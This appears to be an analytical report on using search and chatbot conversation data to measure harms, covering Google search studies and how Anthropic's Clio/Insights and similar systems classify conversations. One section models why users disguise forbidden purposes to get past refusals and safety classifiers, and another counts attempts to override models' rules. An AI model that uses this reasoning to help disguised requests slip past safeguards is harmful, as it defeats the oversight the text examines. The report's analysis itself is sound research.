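Every morning the health departments received a list of suspect restaurants and sent inspectors who didn't know whether Google's system had prompted a visit. The inspectors found serious violations at 52.3% of the 132 restaurants the system had picked, and at 24.7% of the 10,786 they visited for other reasons. Sadilek and colleagues describe the restaurants on the list as 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for city and type of restaurant. The unadjusted rate of serious violations was 2.1 times as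 high.

Comparing Google's list with complaints is a harder test, because complaints also come from people who think a restaurant made them ill. In Chicago, where the city already scanned Twitter for such cases, complaints led inspectors to an unsafe restaurant 39.4% of the time and Google's list did so 52.1% of the time. Most of the Chicago restaurants on the list were in the city's high-risk category, meaning they cook food, cool it, and reheat it on a later day. Within that category the rates were 47.4% and 39.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

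The inspections were a strong benchmark because they were independent of the searches and the inspectors couldn't favour either side. But they measured hygiene, and nobody tested the diners to find out what had made them ill. Sadilek and colleagues also estimated that in 38% of cases the restaurant to blame was not the last one the person had visited. This may explain why complaints are often wrong, since people tend to blame their most recent meal. The estimate calls for similar caution, though, because it comes from the same search and location data as the rest of the system.

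The trial didn't measure how many days sooner searches identified a restaurant than complaints did, and Google had to wait until enough people had fallen ill before it could flag one. But many of the suspect restaurants had not yet had their annual inspection, so the list at least brought it forward. The system missed some unsafe restaurants that complaints had identified, partly because the cities had time to check only a few of its suggestions. Sadilek and colleagues recommend it as an addition to existing inspections.

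### Searches and unknown drug reactions

Drug regulators have a similar problem. After a medicine goes on sale, they depend largely on doctors and patients to report side effects. Reactions that are uncommon, slow to appear, or caused by two drugs together often go unnoticed.

In *Web-scale pharmacovigilance* (2013), White, Tatonetti and colleagues tested whether searches could have revealed a drug interaction before it was publicly known. In 2011, researchers had reported that paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, could raise blood sugar in people who took both. White's team examined the 2010 searches of six million people who had agreed to share them. About 10% of people who had searched for both drugs had also searched for something related to high blood sugar, compared with about 5% and 4% of people who had searched for only one of the drugs.

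The signal was therefore in the logs before the discovery, and news coverage couldn't have created it. But the researchers already knew which drug pair and symptoms to check. Someone without that knowledge would have had to compare a huge number of drug pairs and symptoms, and many pairs would have looked alarming by chance.

In *Toward Enhanced Pharmacovigilance Using Patient-Generated Data on the Internet*, White, Harpaz and colleagues later analysed the searches of 80 million consenting users and checked the results against a widely recognised list of drug reactions. Searches identified the reactions about as well as the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collects. As with flu, combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, improving accuracy by 19%.

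Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013), in *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs*, suggest why searches and reports of adverse reactions might complement each other. Patients and doctors are more likely to report a sudden reaction soon after the first dose. When a milder problem develops over months, people may not connect it to the drug, but they still look up the symptom. Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich found that searches were better at capturing these slower reactions, and they present some that were previously unknown. Lists of known reactions don't include these new ones, so medical research needs to confirm them before anyone can count them as successes for search data.

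### Searches and suicide

Official suicide statistics take a long time to compile, and an early signal could help services prevent deaths. Several teams thought they had found one in search data. Tran and colleagues review studies from the United States, Britain and Asia, many of which reported medium or large correlations between suicide-related searches and suicide rates.

Tran and colleagues noticed two weaknesses in this work. Most of the researchers had chosen their search terms unsystematically, and most had correlated search volumes directly with official death figures. Two series that both have a long-term trend or a seasonal cycle will often correlate even when they are unrelated. Tran and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to each search series to capture its trend, seasonal cycle and resemblance to previous months. They applied the same model to the death figures and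 compared only the variation that the model left unexplained in each.

They did this for the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, with data from 2004 to 2010 or 2012. Some search terms were still associated with deaths, but the associations differed from country to country without any clear pattern. There were also about as many of them as chance alone would produce. (If a researcher tests 100 pairs of unrelated series at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to be related.)

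Searches about suicide could predict deaths only if most of the people searching were having suicidal thoughts and such searches were closely linked to suicidal behaviour. Tran and colleagues doubt both. *How Search Engine Data Enhance the Understanding of Determinants of Suicide*, a study of India, cites American evidence that people who search for ways to end their lives resemble those who attempt suicide, but not those who die by it, so deaths may be the wrong benchmark. Knowing that attempts were rising would also be useful, but few countries count attempts as carefully as deaths.

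In *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried to test the method more fairly by asking people who had used mental health services what they had searched for, instead of guessing what suicidal people search for. The 196 people in their British survey listed search terms, which the researchers reduced to 36. After dropping four for lack of data, they compared monthly searches in England, Wales and Scotland from 2011 to 2022 with suicides among mental health patients and in the whole population. They looked for correlations up to three months ahead and behind. Of 448 correlations, 18 were statistically significant, and none of those was large.

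Not all of the 18 pointed in the same direction. When more people searched for the major suicide prevention charities, there were fewer deaths two to three months later. The searches may have led people to help, though the study can't establish that. If they did, a rise in searches could mean that more people are in danger or that more are getting support, and the count alone would not show which.

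### Repeated downloads and rare terms

Like Heikkinen and Heimonen before them, Bojanić and colleagues averaged downloads from 15 different days, but averaging can't supply numbers that Google has withheld. For nine of their 32 remaining terms, they had to fill in missing months by drawing a straight line between the months on either side.

Moon and Barlev also tested what makes repeated downloads of a series disagree. They compared searches containing "I'm sad" with Google's broad topic "Sadness", for the whole country and for single states, by the day and by the week. Reliability was lower for the rarer phrase, for smaller populations and for shorter intervals. Early detection tends to need data of this kind, on a specific phrase in one area over the past few days.

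Google also revises its past search data. In 2019 a group of researchers reported sudden jumps in searches for words such as "pregnancy" at the start of 2011, when Google had changed its methods. When Moon and Barlev repeated the queries, the jumps had gone. On 6 November 2023, they found that nearly every term they looked up, anywhere in the world, showed a spike or a collapse on 30 October. A few days later these had disappeared as well. Researchers studying past searches can wait for such errors to disappear, but anyone monitoring the data that week would have had to decide whether the changes reflected a real event.

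Even a reliable series can stop measuring what it used to. A study of British searches had found that interest in the topic "Boredom" had a correlation of 0.85 with how bored people told pollsters they were. But on 5 June 2023, when the answer to Wordle, a popular online word puzzle, was "ennui", the topic rose more than ten standard deviations above its average. That spike was larger than the one in March 2020, when Britain's first Covid lockdown began and a lot of people really were bored. An automatic alarm that ranked events by size would have put the puzzle above the lockdown.

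### What the successes had in common

The restaurant and drug studies compared groups of people over the same period. If a newspaper runs a story about food poisoning, or Google changes its suggestions, searches will probably rise among the customers of every restaurant in the city, and the worst restaurants will still stand out. Flu Trends compared one week with another, so anything that changed how the whole country searched looked like a change in flu levels. The suicide studies by Tran and colleagues and by Bojanić and colleagues have the same weakness. Comparing groups removes the kind of error that ruined Flu Trends, but it can still mislead. The dispute over Obama's vote shows this, because places with more racist searches differ from other places in many ways.

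The restaurant and drug researchers could also link one person's activities, such as eating somewhere and later searching for symptoms, or looking up two drugs and also high blood sugar. Google Trends removes these links before publishing its data. The strongest results therefore came from records that only a search company, or researchers working with one, could analyse. Sadilek and colleagues protected individuals with differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person, but they applied it after the system had made the links.

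Where researchers had to compare one period with another, searches worked best as a small correction to recent official figures. Wu and Brynjolfsson built past sales into their model, and the most accurate flu estimates used the CDC's data as well as Google's. Google could have used the CDC's weekly figures to correct its own model, but it made few changes between 2009 and 2013 while the errors continued in the same direction. Frequent correction isn't possible for suicide, because the official figures take years to complete. Bojanić and colleagues had to rely on projections for the most recent two or three years of patient deaths.

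In all of these studies, the researchers also knew roughly what they were looking for. Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich could find unknown drug reactions, but only by matching named drugs with named symptoms. A new disease may not have a name yet, and when it gets one, a model built on old data will not include it. During the 2009 pandemic, large numbers of Americans searched for "swine flu". Flu Trends did not count those searches, because Google had chosen its queries by how well they followed flu in earlier years. Including the term might not have solved the problem, since many of those people were healthy and had just seen the news. When Cook and colleagues later assessed the model, they left out two weeks in late April and early May, when most Americans first heard of the virus, because media attention had made the search figures so erratic.

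## How conversations become category counts

Anthropic Insights draws its categories from a model's summaries of the conversations, so unlike Google Flu Trends, it doesn't need a list of queries chosen in advance. But each count depends on several judgements by models, and a change in any of them can change the count.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a volunteer at a community centre asks Claude to write an example of a scam text from someone pretending to be the recipient's grandson. He wants to print it in a leaflet warning pensioners. He then asks for a Spanish translation, and finally for a cake recipe for the leaflet's launch party.

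Anthropic Insights starts with a set of questions about the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent, but most need a model. Tamkin and colleagues document the 2024 version in detail. In that version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. For the volunteer, it might write that the user wanted a sample scam message for a leaflet about fraud, with a Spanish translation. This summary omits the cake, and the next steps can't recover it because they use only the summary.

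A second model then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that marks a position in an abstract space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share few words.

Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into clusters. It places a number of centres, k, among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

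total = sum over all conversations of (distance from the summary to its cluster's centre)²

Every summary goes into exactly one cluster, even if it is far from that cluster's centre. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the dataset but keep the values secret, because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would be too little to form its own cluster.

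A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then named the clusters. For each one, it received 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and wrote a title and description to distinguish the two sets. The volunteer's conversation might end up in "Write fraud-awareness materials for older people" or in "Write scam texts impersonating relatives", depending on which cluster's centre was closer.

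Finally, the model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and renames the categories to fit their contents. One estimate put the total cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which formed 1,000 clusters that were grouped into 100 broader categories and then into 10. The top categories can be very broad. In examples that Tamkin and colleagues give from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a question about metaphysics and one about the load on a graphics chip both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

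To count searches for a term such as "grandson scam", software only has to check whether each query contains it, so anyone with the same records would get the same number. The count can't distinguish the volunteer from a fraudster or a worried grandmother, but the reason is clear, since the software matches only the words. The matching rule also stays the same when a company updates its models.

### How accurately the system sorts topics

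Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on conversations whose correct categories they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. The system placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

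This test was easier than real use. The researchers gave the system the 20 correct topics to choose from, while in normal use it has to make up its own. When they let it do so, the results were mostly sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went into a category that also covered fixing technology problems. The conversations may also have been tidier than real ones, and easier for Claude to classify, because Claude had written them.

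On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, the kind of content that matters most for detecting harm, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

In a manual check of 200 summaries of real conversations, 96% were accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones summarized long conversations on several topics, and they tended to keep the more harmful requests and drop others. In a manual review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

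Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that these figures apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. The 2024 paper did not validate facets about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. It did test one other judgement, a 1-to-5 score for how concerning a conversation was, which had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores. An analyst looking for people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot would have to ask about feelings and behaviour, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how well that would work.

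### How labels mislead

One of the warnings Anthropic wrote for the three outside groups that used the tool in the spring of 2026 concerns facet questions that force an answer. If a facet is the user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one for every conversation, including those that never mention running. It might record someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a facet is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a problem in all of them. Anthropic recommends offering a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to pick out relevant conversations first.

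Small differences in a question's wording can also change the results. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks (Anthropic, 2026). The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that had worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had distorted them. No one can read the underlying conversations in such a study, so other mistakes of this kind may have gone unnoticed.

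Cluster titles also tend to exaggerate harm. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes sense for safety staff, who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real case, but ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". If half the people in the volunteer's cluster were writing leaflets and half were fraudsters, the title might well mention only the fraud.

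Each conversation can belong to only one cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, covered several topics. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, because Claude words its summaries differently each time. One run might put 300 conversations about scam messages into a single cluster, and the next might split them into clusters of 180 and 120. Someone who followed only the largest cluster would see a 40% fall even though the data hadn't changed. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish, so one label may cover unrelated activities.

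Anthropic strongly advises against treating clusters as measurements of how often a harm occurs. It recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using the open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. Fixed categories have the same definitions in every run, and researchers can compare the classifier's labels with human judgements to estimate the expression rate and the false-match rate.

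The drawback is that someone has to think of the category first, as with a search term. Open-ended clusters might reveal a new kind of fraud, but Anthropic would then have to define it and write a classifier before it could tell whether the fraud was spreading. It could measure earlier growth only if it still had the older conversations.

### How OpenAI, Microsoft and Google classify use

Most published figures on chatbot use already rely on fixed categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026), a study of work activities, compares the methods. It reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to match about a million ChatGPT conversations with activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and that Microsoft used GPT-4o to do the same for 200,000 Copilot conversations. Anthropic has also used O*NET, and in January 2026 it added standard questions, such as whether a conversation is for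 work, education or personal use (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI also divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. A message counts as expressing if the user shares views or feelings but wants neither information nor action. A man who asks ChatGPT whether his neighbours are spying on him wants information, so his message would count as asking even if he is frightened.

Fixed categories can still force a model to answer when a message is unclear. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints the instructions it gave a model for classifying Australian conversations from WildChat. The model had to answer 1 if a message was likely to be part of someone's work ("rewrite this HR complaint") and 0 if not ("does ice reduce pimples?"), with no option for unclear cases. A Microsoft study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), allowed "unclear" for messages such as "hello".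 Its model first wrote a short profile of each user from all their conversations, then classified the conversations one by one. The profile supplies context that a single message lacks, but a mistake in it could affect how all of that person's conversations are classified.

Studies also differ in what they count. OpenAI counts messages, so a long conversation has more weight than a short one. *How People Use ChatGPT* labelled every user message and gave each conversation its most common label, so one request for a cake recipe would not change the label of a conversation that was mostly about something else. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways, one of which gave more weight to long conversations.

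The most detailed accuracy figures come from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 14.7 million interactions from April 2026. Google's Gemini models separated work from other uses, summarised the conversations, and matched clusters of summaries to official lists of occupations and household activities. To test the system, the researchers had Gemini write conversations for known categories, with deliberate typing errors and vague fragments.

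| Choice | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 2 | 93.7% |
| Major occupational group | 23 | 71.6% |
| Occupation | 1,016 | 42.5% |
| Specific work task | 18,797 | 22.6% |

Some of these errors come from the categories themselves. A request for help with a department's budget could come from a manager or a financial specialist. Iscenko and colleagues cite older research in which employees and their employers disagreed about the employee's detailed occupation 48% of the time. *ShareChat* reports 82% accuracy for its 24 topics, based on 100 messages that two of its authors labelled. The two first had to settle some disagreements about the labels. But accuracy drops steeply as categories become more specific, and a category for a particular new fraud would have to be quite specific.

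A "none of the above" option avoids forced answers, but new uses can still be missed if researchers discard the conversations marked that way. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied how people make and edit images with Gemini. They sorted 2.1 million conversations into five broad purposes and applied 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to remove a person from a picture. They left out conversations marked "none of the above" and clusters of fewer than 50. That was reasonable for comparing known uses, but it probably would have removed an unfamiliar one.

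Companies' category counts are hard to compare because their definitions and scope differ. Axios' *Google* (2026) reported that Google had found little automation, broadly in line with earlier research by OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic's figure was higher. Google found that attempts to automate a whole task made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work. An earlier Anthropic study put automation at 43% of use. But Anthropic counts asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual as automation, and its figure isn't limited to one kind of work. The gap may therefore be due more to these differences in measurement than to differences in how people use the products.

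### When the product changes

A company can also change its own counts by changing its products. In its economic report for June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared similar work in its chat products and in Claude Code, its coding tool. A typical chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. A count of messages would therefore give the same job much less weight after a user switched to Claude Code. Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and a gap remained when both products used the same model.

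When people move some of their work to another product, each remaining use makes up a larger share of the first product's conversations. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was continuing to move from Claude.ai to its API, which lets software use Claude directly. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February, down from 24% in November. If 20 of every 100 chat conversations are about coding and half of those move to the API, 90 conversations remain and every other category's share rises by 11%. A harmful use would then seem to be growing even if the same people were doing it just as often.

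New models also bring new uses. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that within a week of Google launching its Nano Banana image model in 2025, 10 million people had started using the Gemini app and users had made more than 200 million images. A rise in requests to alter photographs of other people after such a launch could reflect a real increase in harm. But it wouldn't show that more people wanted to alter these photographs than before, since many may have lacked a tool that worked.

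A new refusal policy can affect the data in several ways. Iscenko and colleagues excluded prompts that received no response, for example because they broke Google's rules, so if Google blocked more requests, recorded harmful use would fall even if people kept trying. Anthropic Insights can include refused requests, but its summaries may mention the refusal, which could move a request into a different cluster. A user who gets a refusal may also start again with different wording, so that one plan becomes several conversations. Counts of users' moods could change too. Anthropic reports that the Oxford group found people pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, although this doesn't prove that the refusals caused it.

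Suggested prompts would probably work like the search suggestions that Google removed in 2016. If a chatbot's opening screen had a button labeled "Check a message for scams", conversations about scams would increase, whether or not there were more scams.

The timing of a sample also affects the counts. Anthropic's earlier economic reports each used seven days of data, but the June report used continuous samples. In those samples, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing a seven-day sample from that week with one from May would have shown a sharp drop in tax-related conversations.

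### Relabelling old conversations

Companies also replace the models that do the labelling. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep upgrading theirs to the latest versions of Claude. An upgrade should improve the labels, but it can still spoil comparisons between counts made before and after it.

Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 conversations in January involve a certain harm, and that by July the number has risen to 750. The old labelling model catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations. The new one catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.2%. Applying the earlier formula to conversations instead of people gives these counts:

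| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 750 | +50% |
| Old model's count | 898 | 1,096 | +22% |
| New model's count | 649 | 874 | +35% |

If the company switched models between the two dates, it would publish 898 for January and 874 for July. A harm that had grown by half would appear to have fallen by 3%, because the better model makes fewer false matches.

The company can check for this by running the new model on a sample of January's conversations. The drop from 898 to 649 is then the effect of the new model, and the rise from 649 to 874 reflects the change in use. The rise still understates that change because both counts include false matches, but it is in the right direction. This check works for fixed categories but not for open-ended clusters, which would differ between the two runs even without a new model.

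The check also requires the company to have kept the old conversations. Google's final ATLAS dataset contains neither the conversations nor their individual summaries, so Google would need to go back to its original logs. A company that deletes conversations quickly could run both models side by side for a month before retiring the old one. Iscenko and colleagues made a similar comparison between the small model they used for sorting and more powerful versions of Gemini. The classifications agreed well, but they covered categories of work and daily life, not harms.

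Relabelling can't correct for a new refusal policy or a new button, because those change the conversations themselves. Anthropic drew a sample for METR, an evaluator of AI models and one of the outside groups in Anthropic's programme, from a period that spanned the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare aggregate results from before and after. But anything else that happened around the release would affect that comparison too. A more reliable test would give the change to a randomly chosen half of users first and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

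Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a company's private data, so they depend on the company to say when it changed its methods and how much the counts moved. In its March report, Anthropic replaced the 2010 edition of the US occupation codes with the 2019 edition, which makes comparisons with its earlier reports less certain. Anthropic mentioned this in a footnote, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

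## Whether people tell a chatbot what they really want

Most chatbot users, most of the time, have as little reason to lie as someone using a search engine. A gardener asking why her tomato leaves are turning yellow is one example. But Wu and Brynjolfsson trusted searches because nobody has to bargain with a search engine, which rarely refuses a query or closes an account. A chatbot company may do both, and may even contact the police, so someone with a forbidden purpose can gain by disguising it.

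### When a false description pays

A simple comparison shows who has a reason to mislead. Let V be the value of a useful answer to the user, r the chance that the chatbot refuses a truthful request, and L the expected cost of any penalty, such as losing the account. Telling the truth is then worth:

(1 − r) × V − L

A false description changes the chance of refusal to r′ and the expected penalty to L′. It also makes the answer less useful by some amount, d, because the chatbot is now answering a slightly different question. The false description is worth:

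(1 − r′) × (V − d) − L′

The gardener faces almost no risk of refusal or penalty, so if V is 10 and d is 3, telling the truth is worth 10 to her and giving a false description is worth 7. If someone has a purpose the company forbids, and the chatbot refuses 90% of the time when he admits it and 10% of the time when he doesn't, telling the truth is worth 1 to him and giving a false description is worth 6.3, even without penalties.

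The size of d differs between users. Someone who asks whether her symptoms are dangerous needs an answer that fits the facts, so she would lose a lot by lying. Someone who wants a well-written letter would lose less by lying about why he wants it, because the reason has little effect on the letter's quality. As companies get better at refusing harmful requests, people have more reason to disguise them, so open requests could become rarer even if just as many people want to do harm.

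*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that chatbots gave less help when a harmful aim was explicit.

People may also leave a dishonest purpose unstated even when they risk no penalty. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants told machines how to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80% of people cheated when they could set a general goal, and fewer did when they had to write explicit rules. A classifier that reads such a vague instruction may find nothing dishonest to count.

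Nobody can easily measure how often users disguise their purposes, because a successful disguise looks like an ordinary request. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't definitively determine what users intend and may overlook misuse when people lie about their purposes. They list this among the system's fundamental limitations, separately from errors that better models might fix. A more capable model could detect more inconsistencies in a user's account, but it would still have only that account as evidence.

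### What people confide

There is also plenty of evidence that people are candid with chatbots, sometimes more than with their friends. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 American adults about their use of AI. Among those who used it, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a person close to them or a professional such as a doctor. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot and benefits if people worry about what they have revealed to other chatbots, but smaller studies by researchers have had similar results.

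In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of an AI diary, participants shared things they wouldn't normally tell other people, including the death of a relative, mainly because the system didn't seem to judge them. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost everyone said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants gave a chatbot interviewer more personal information than they needed to. Letting them edit the transcript with an AI's help reduced this oversharing.

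Ordinary users clearly reveal a lot to ChatGPT. Their chat histories show what they really typed, which interviews and surveys can't. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States and Europe to request their complete histories from OpenAI and donate them. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations going back to December 2022, so the donors had written much of the text before anyone asked to study it. A model labeled 35% of the conversations as containing personal information. Its labels matched the researchers' own about 79% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain, and people with something serious to hide probably didn't volunteer.

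Length also helps, partly because it adds context. These conversations averaged six exchanges each, and a person who keeps up a false story for that long has to make every question fit it, which makes the deception harder.

People sometimes hold back even when they have no forbidden purpose. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details. Some participants gave details they openly described as fictitious, and a larger number gave vague or incomplete answers. Nobody gave openly fictitious details to the version that came across as empathetic.

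False names and vague addresses have little effect on a count of topics. If a woman asking about debt calls herself Anna instead of Maria, her conversation still goes into the debt category. The count becomes less accurate when she conceals the debt.

The findings on confession and on cheating are compatible, because people lie partly to avoid embarrassment and partly to get something. A chatbot that doesn't seem to judge them removes much of the first motive, but it leaves the second and may make lying more comfortable. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people were more dishonest with machines than with humans, and in which those who intended to cheat tended to prefer a machine. The experimenters attributed this largely to people worrying less about their image. The paper adds that people may cheat less if they think a machine is good at catching lies, as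 users of a closely monitored chatbot might. So a chatbot's records may contain unusually honest accounts of things people are ashamed of, but unusually dishonest ones from people attempting fraud.

### Misleading text from honest users and machines

Text can mislead a classifier even if nobody means to deceive it. In the earlier formula, some misleading text lowers a, the expression rate, because real cases go uncounted, and some raises b, the false-match rate.

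| Source of misleading text | Main effect on the count of a harm | Whether it averages out |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed purposes | Lowers a | No, because people with the same purpose have the same reason to hide it |
| Fiction and role-play | Raises b, and lowers a if real requests pass as fiction | Only between groups or periods with similar amounts of fiction |
| People testing the model | Raises b | No, because they copy prompts and respond to the same news |
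| Coordinated accounts | Raises b if one operator counts as many people | No |
| Prompts written by software | Either | No, because one template repeats the same error |
| Suggestions from the chatbot | Raises b | No, because the company can change them for everyone at once |

Fiction leads safety classifiers to flag some harmless conversations and miss some concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster that another model had rated as concerning, which consisted of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, role-play accounted for 6.4% of conversations, and its share was nearly three times as high with GPT-4o as with the older GPT-3.5. If a classifier mistook a small, constant fraction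 of role-play for real threats, the share of conversations containing these false threats would have nearly tripled too.

People who test chatbots leave a different kind of false evidence. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare models. They used a list of phrases and an automatic content filter to look for hostility and pressure directed at the models. Of the messages that either method flagged, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. Copies were most common among attempts to override a model's rules, where 6,403 flagged messages contained 2,199 distinct texts.

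Zeng and colleagues then had a model check samples of the flagged messages, and counted quotations, fiction, code and translation requests as false matches. Correcting for these lowered their estimate of mistreatment from 3.0% of user messages to 0.90%. They warn that neither rate applies to ordinary chatbot use, since visitors to such a site come to test models. But users of any chatbot could do the same on a smaller scale after a new model comes out or a prompt becomes popular online, and their testing would look like a sudden rise in harmful intent.

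Coordinated accounts distort the count of people even when the data shows the topic correctly. Besides the spam network described earlier, Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, which made one operation look like many users. They also found a few accounts that were reselling access to Claude, so many customers probably appeared in the data as a few heavy users.

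Software now writes some prompts. A person might ask an AI agent to organise a trip, and the agent then sends a model dozens of instructions that the person never sees. These prompts are unlikely to be deliberately misleading, but they contain a developer's standard wording as well as the user's request. Suppose that a training program for debt collectors begins every session with "You are an angry customer who refuses to pay". A classifier meant to detect angry customers might count every trainee. If the developer rewrote that line, those sessions could drop out of the count even if the training stayed the same.

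Anthropic found that when many unrelated people use the same tool, phrases from the tool's own text can survive several stages of summary and appear in the descriptions of their clusters. Outside experts who examined one set of results could link a cluster to a popular open-source project from such phrases. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they repeat less of this wording, though the tool's prompts would still influence which conversations are grouped together.

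The chatbot can also supply ideas that look like the user's own intentions. Karnam and colleagues found that, in conversations with more than one exchange, users followed a suggestion or answered a question from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data. If a woman mentions that she feels lonely, ChatGPT offers to play an old friend, and she accepts, she begins a role-play that she may never have thought of requesting. Such offers can distort a count in the same way as suggested searches.

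### Which harms people are candid about

Fraudsters are probably the least candid offenders. They gain from hiding their purpose, and an answer to a disguised request may still be useful to them. Some will ask openly because they are careless or don't know the rules, but a count of open requests would mostly measure carelessness. Their targets have reason to be candid. A pensioner who asks whether a suspicious message is real needs to copy it accurately, and she has no reason to fear losing her account. A new kind of fraud might therefore show up sooner in questions from potential victims than in requests from fraudsters. An analyst would still need to allow for news coverage, which could prompt people to check messages they would otherwise have ignored.

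People running influence campaigns seem to be more candid than this reasoning would predict. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for political misuse. Most of the election-related activity it removed involved general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. Many of these users may have seen nothing wrong with their requests, since campaigning is legal. But openly political requests are easier to find. Anthropic would have been less likely to detect a covert campaign that presented its work as ordinary marketing, unless many accounts asked for similar things.

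People who are thinking about harming themselves have good reasons both to speak openly and to stay silent. Someone who wants comfort or advice gets little from describing a different problem, and the studies of disclosure suggest that people discuss distress with chatbots. But some companies can alert guardians, a contact the user has chosen, or a crisis service. Some users may welcome that, while a teenager who hasn't told his parents may say nothing. Nobody can tell from the count how many people were too afraid to type anything.

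Emotional dependence rarely gives people a reason to deceive a chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that when people disclosed a lot about themselves, they often told personal and emotionally intense stories. Using chatbots for companionship was also more strongly associated with low well-being among people who disclosed more. The researchers couldn't tell which caused which, and they point out that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion. Someone who describes her loneliness in detail may still not say, or know, that she depends on the chatbot.

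A user's behaviour may be better evidence of dependence than anything she says. Karnam and colleagues labelled ChatGPT's role in each exchange and found that the share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. This share doesn't measure dependence, since one companion exchange was enough to be counted. The role labels were also only 72% accurate. But an analyst with access to whole histories could look for people whose companion conversations grew longer and more frequent, without waiting for them to describe themselves as dependent.

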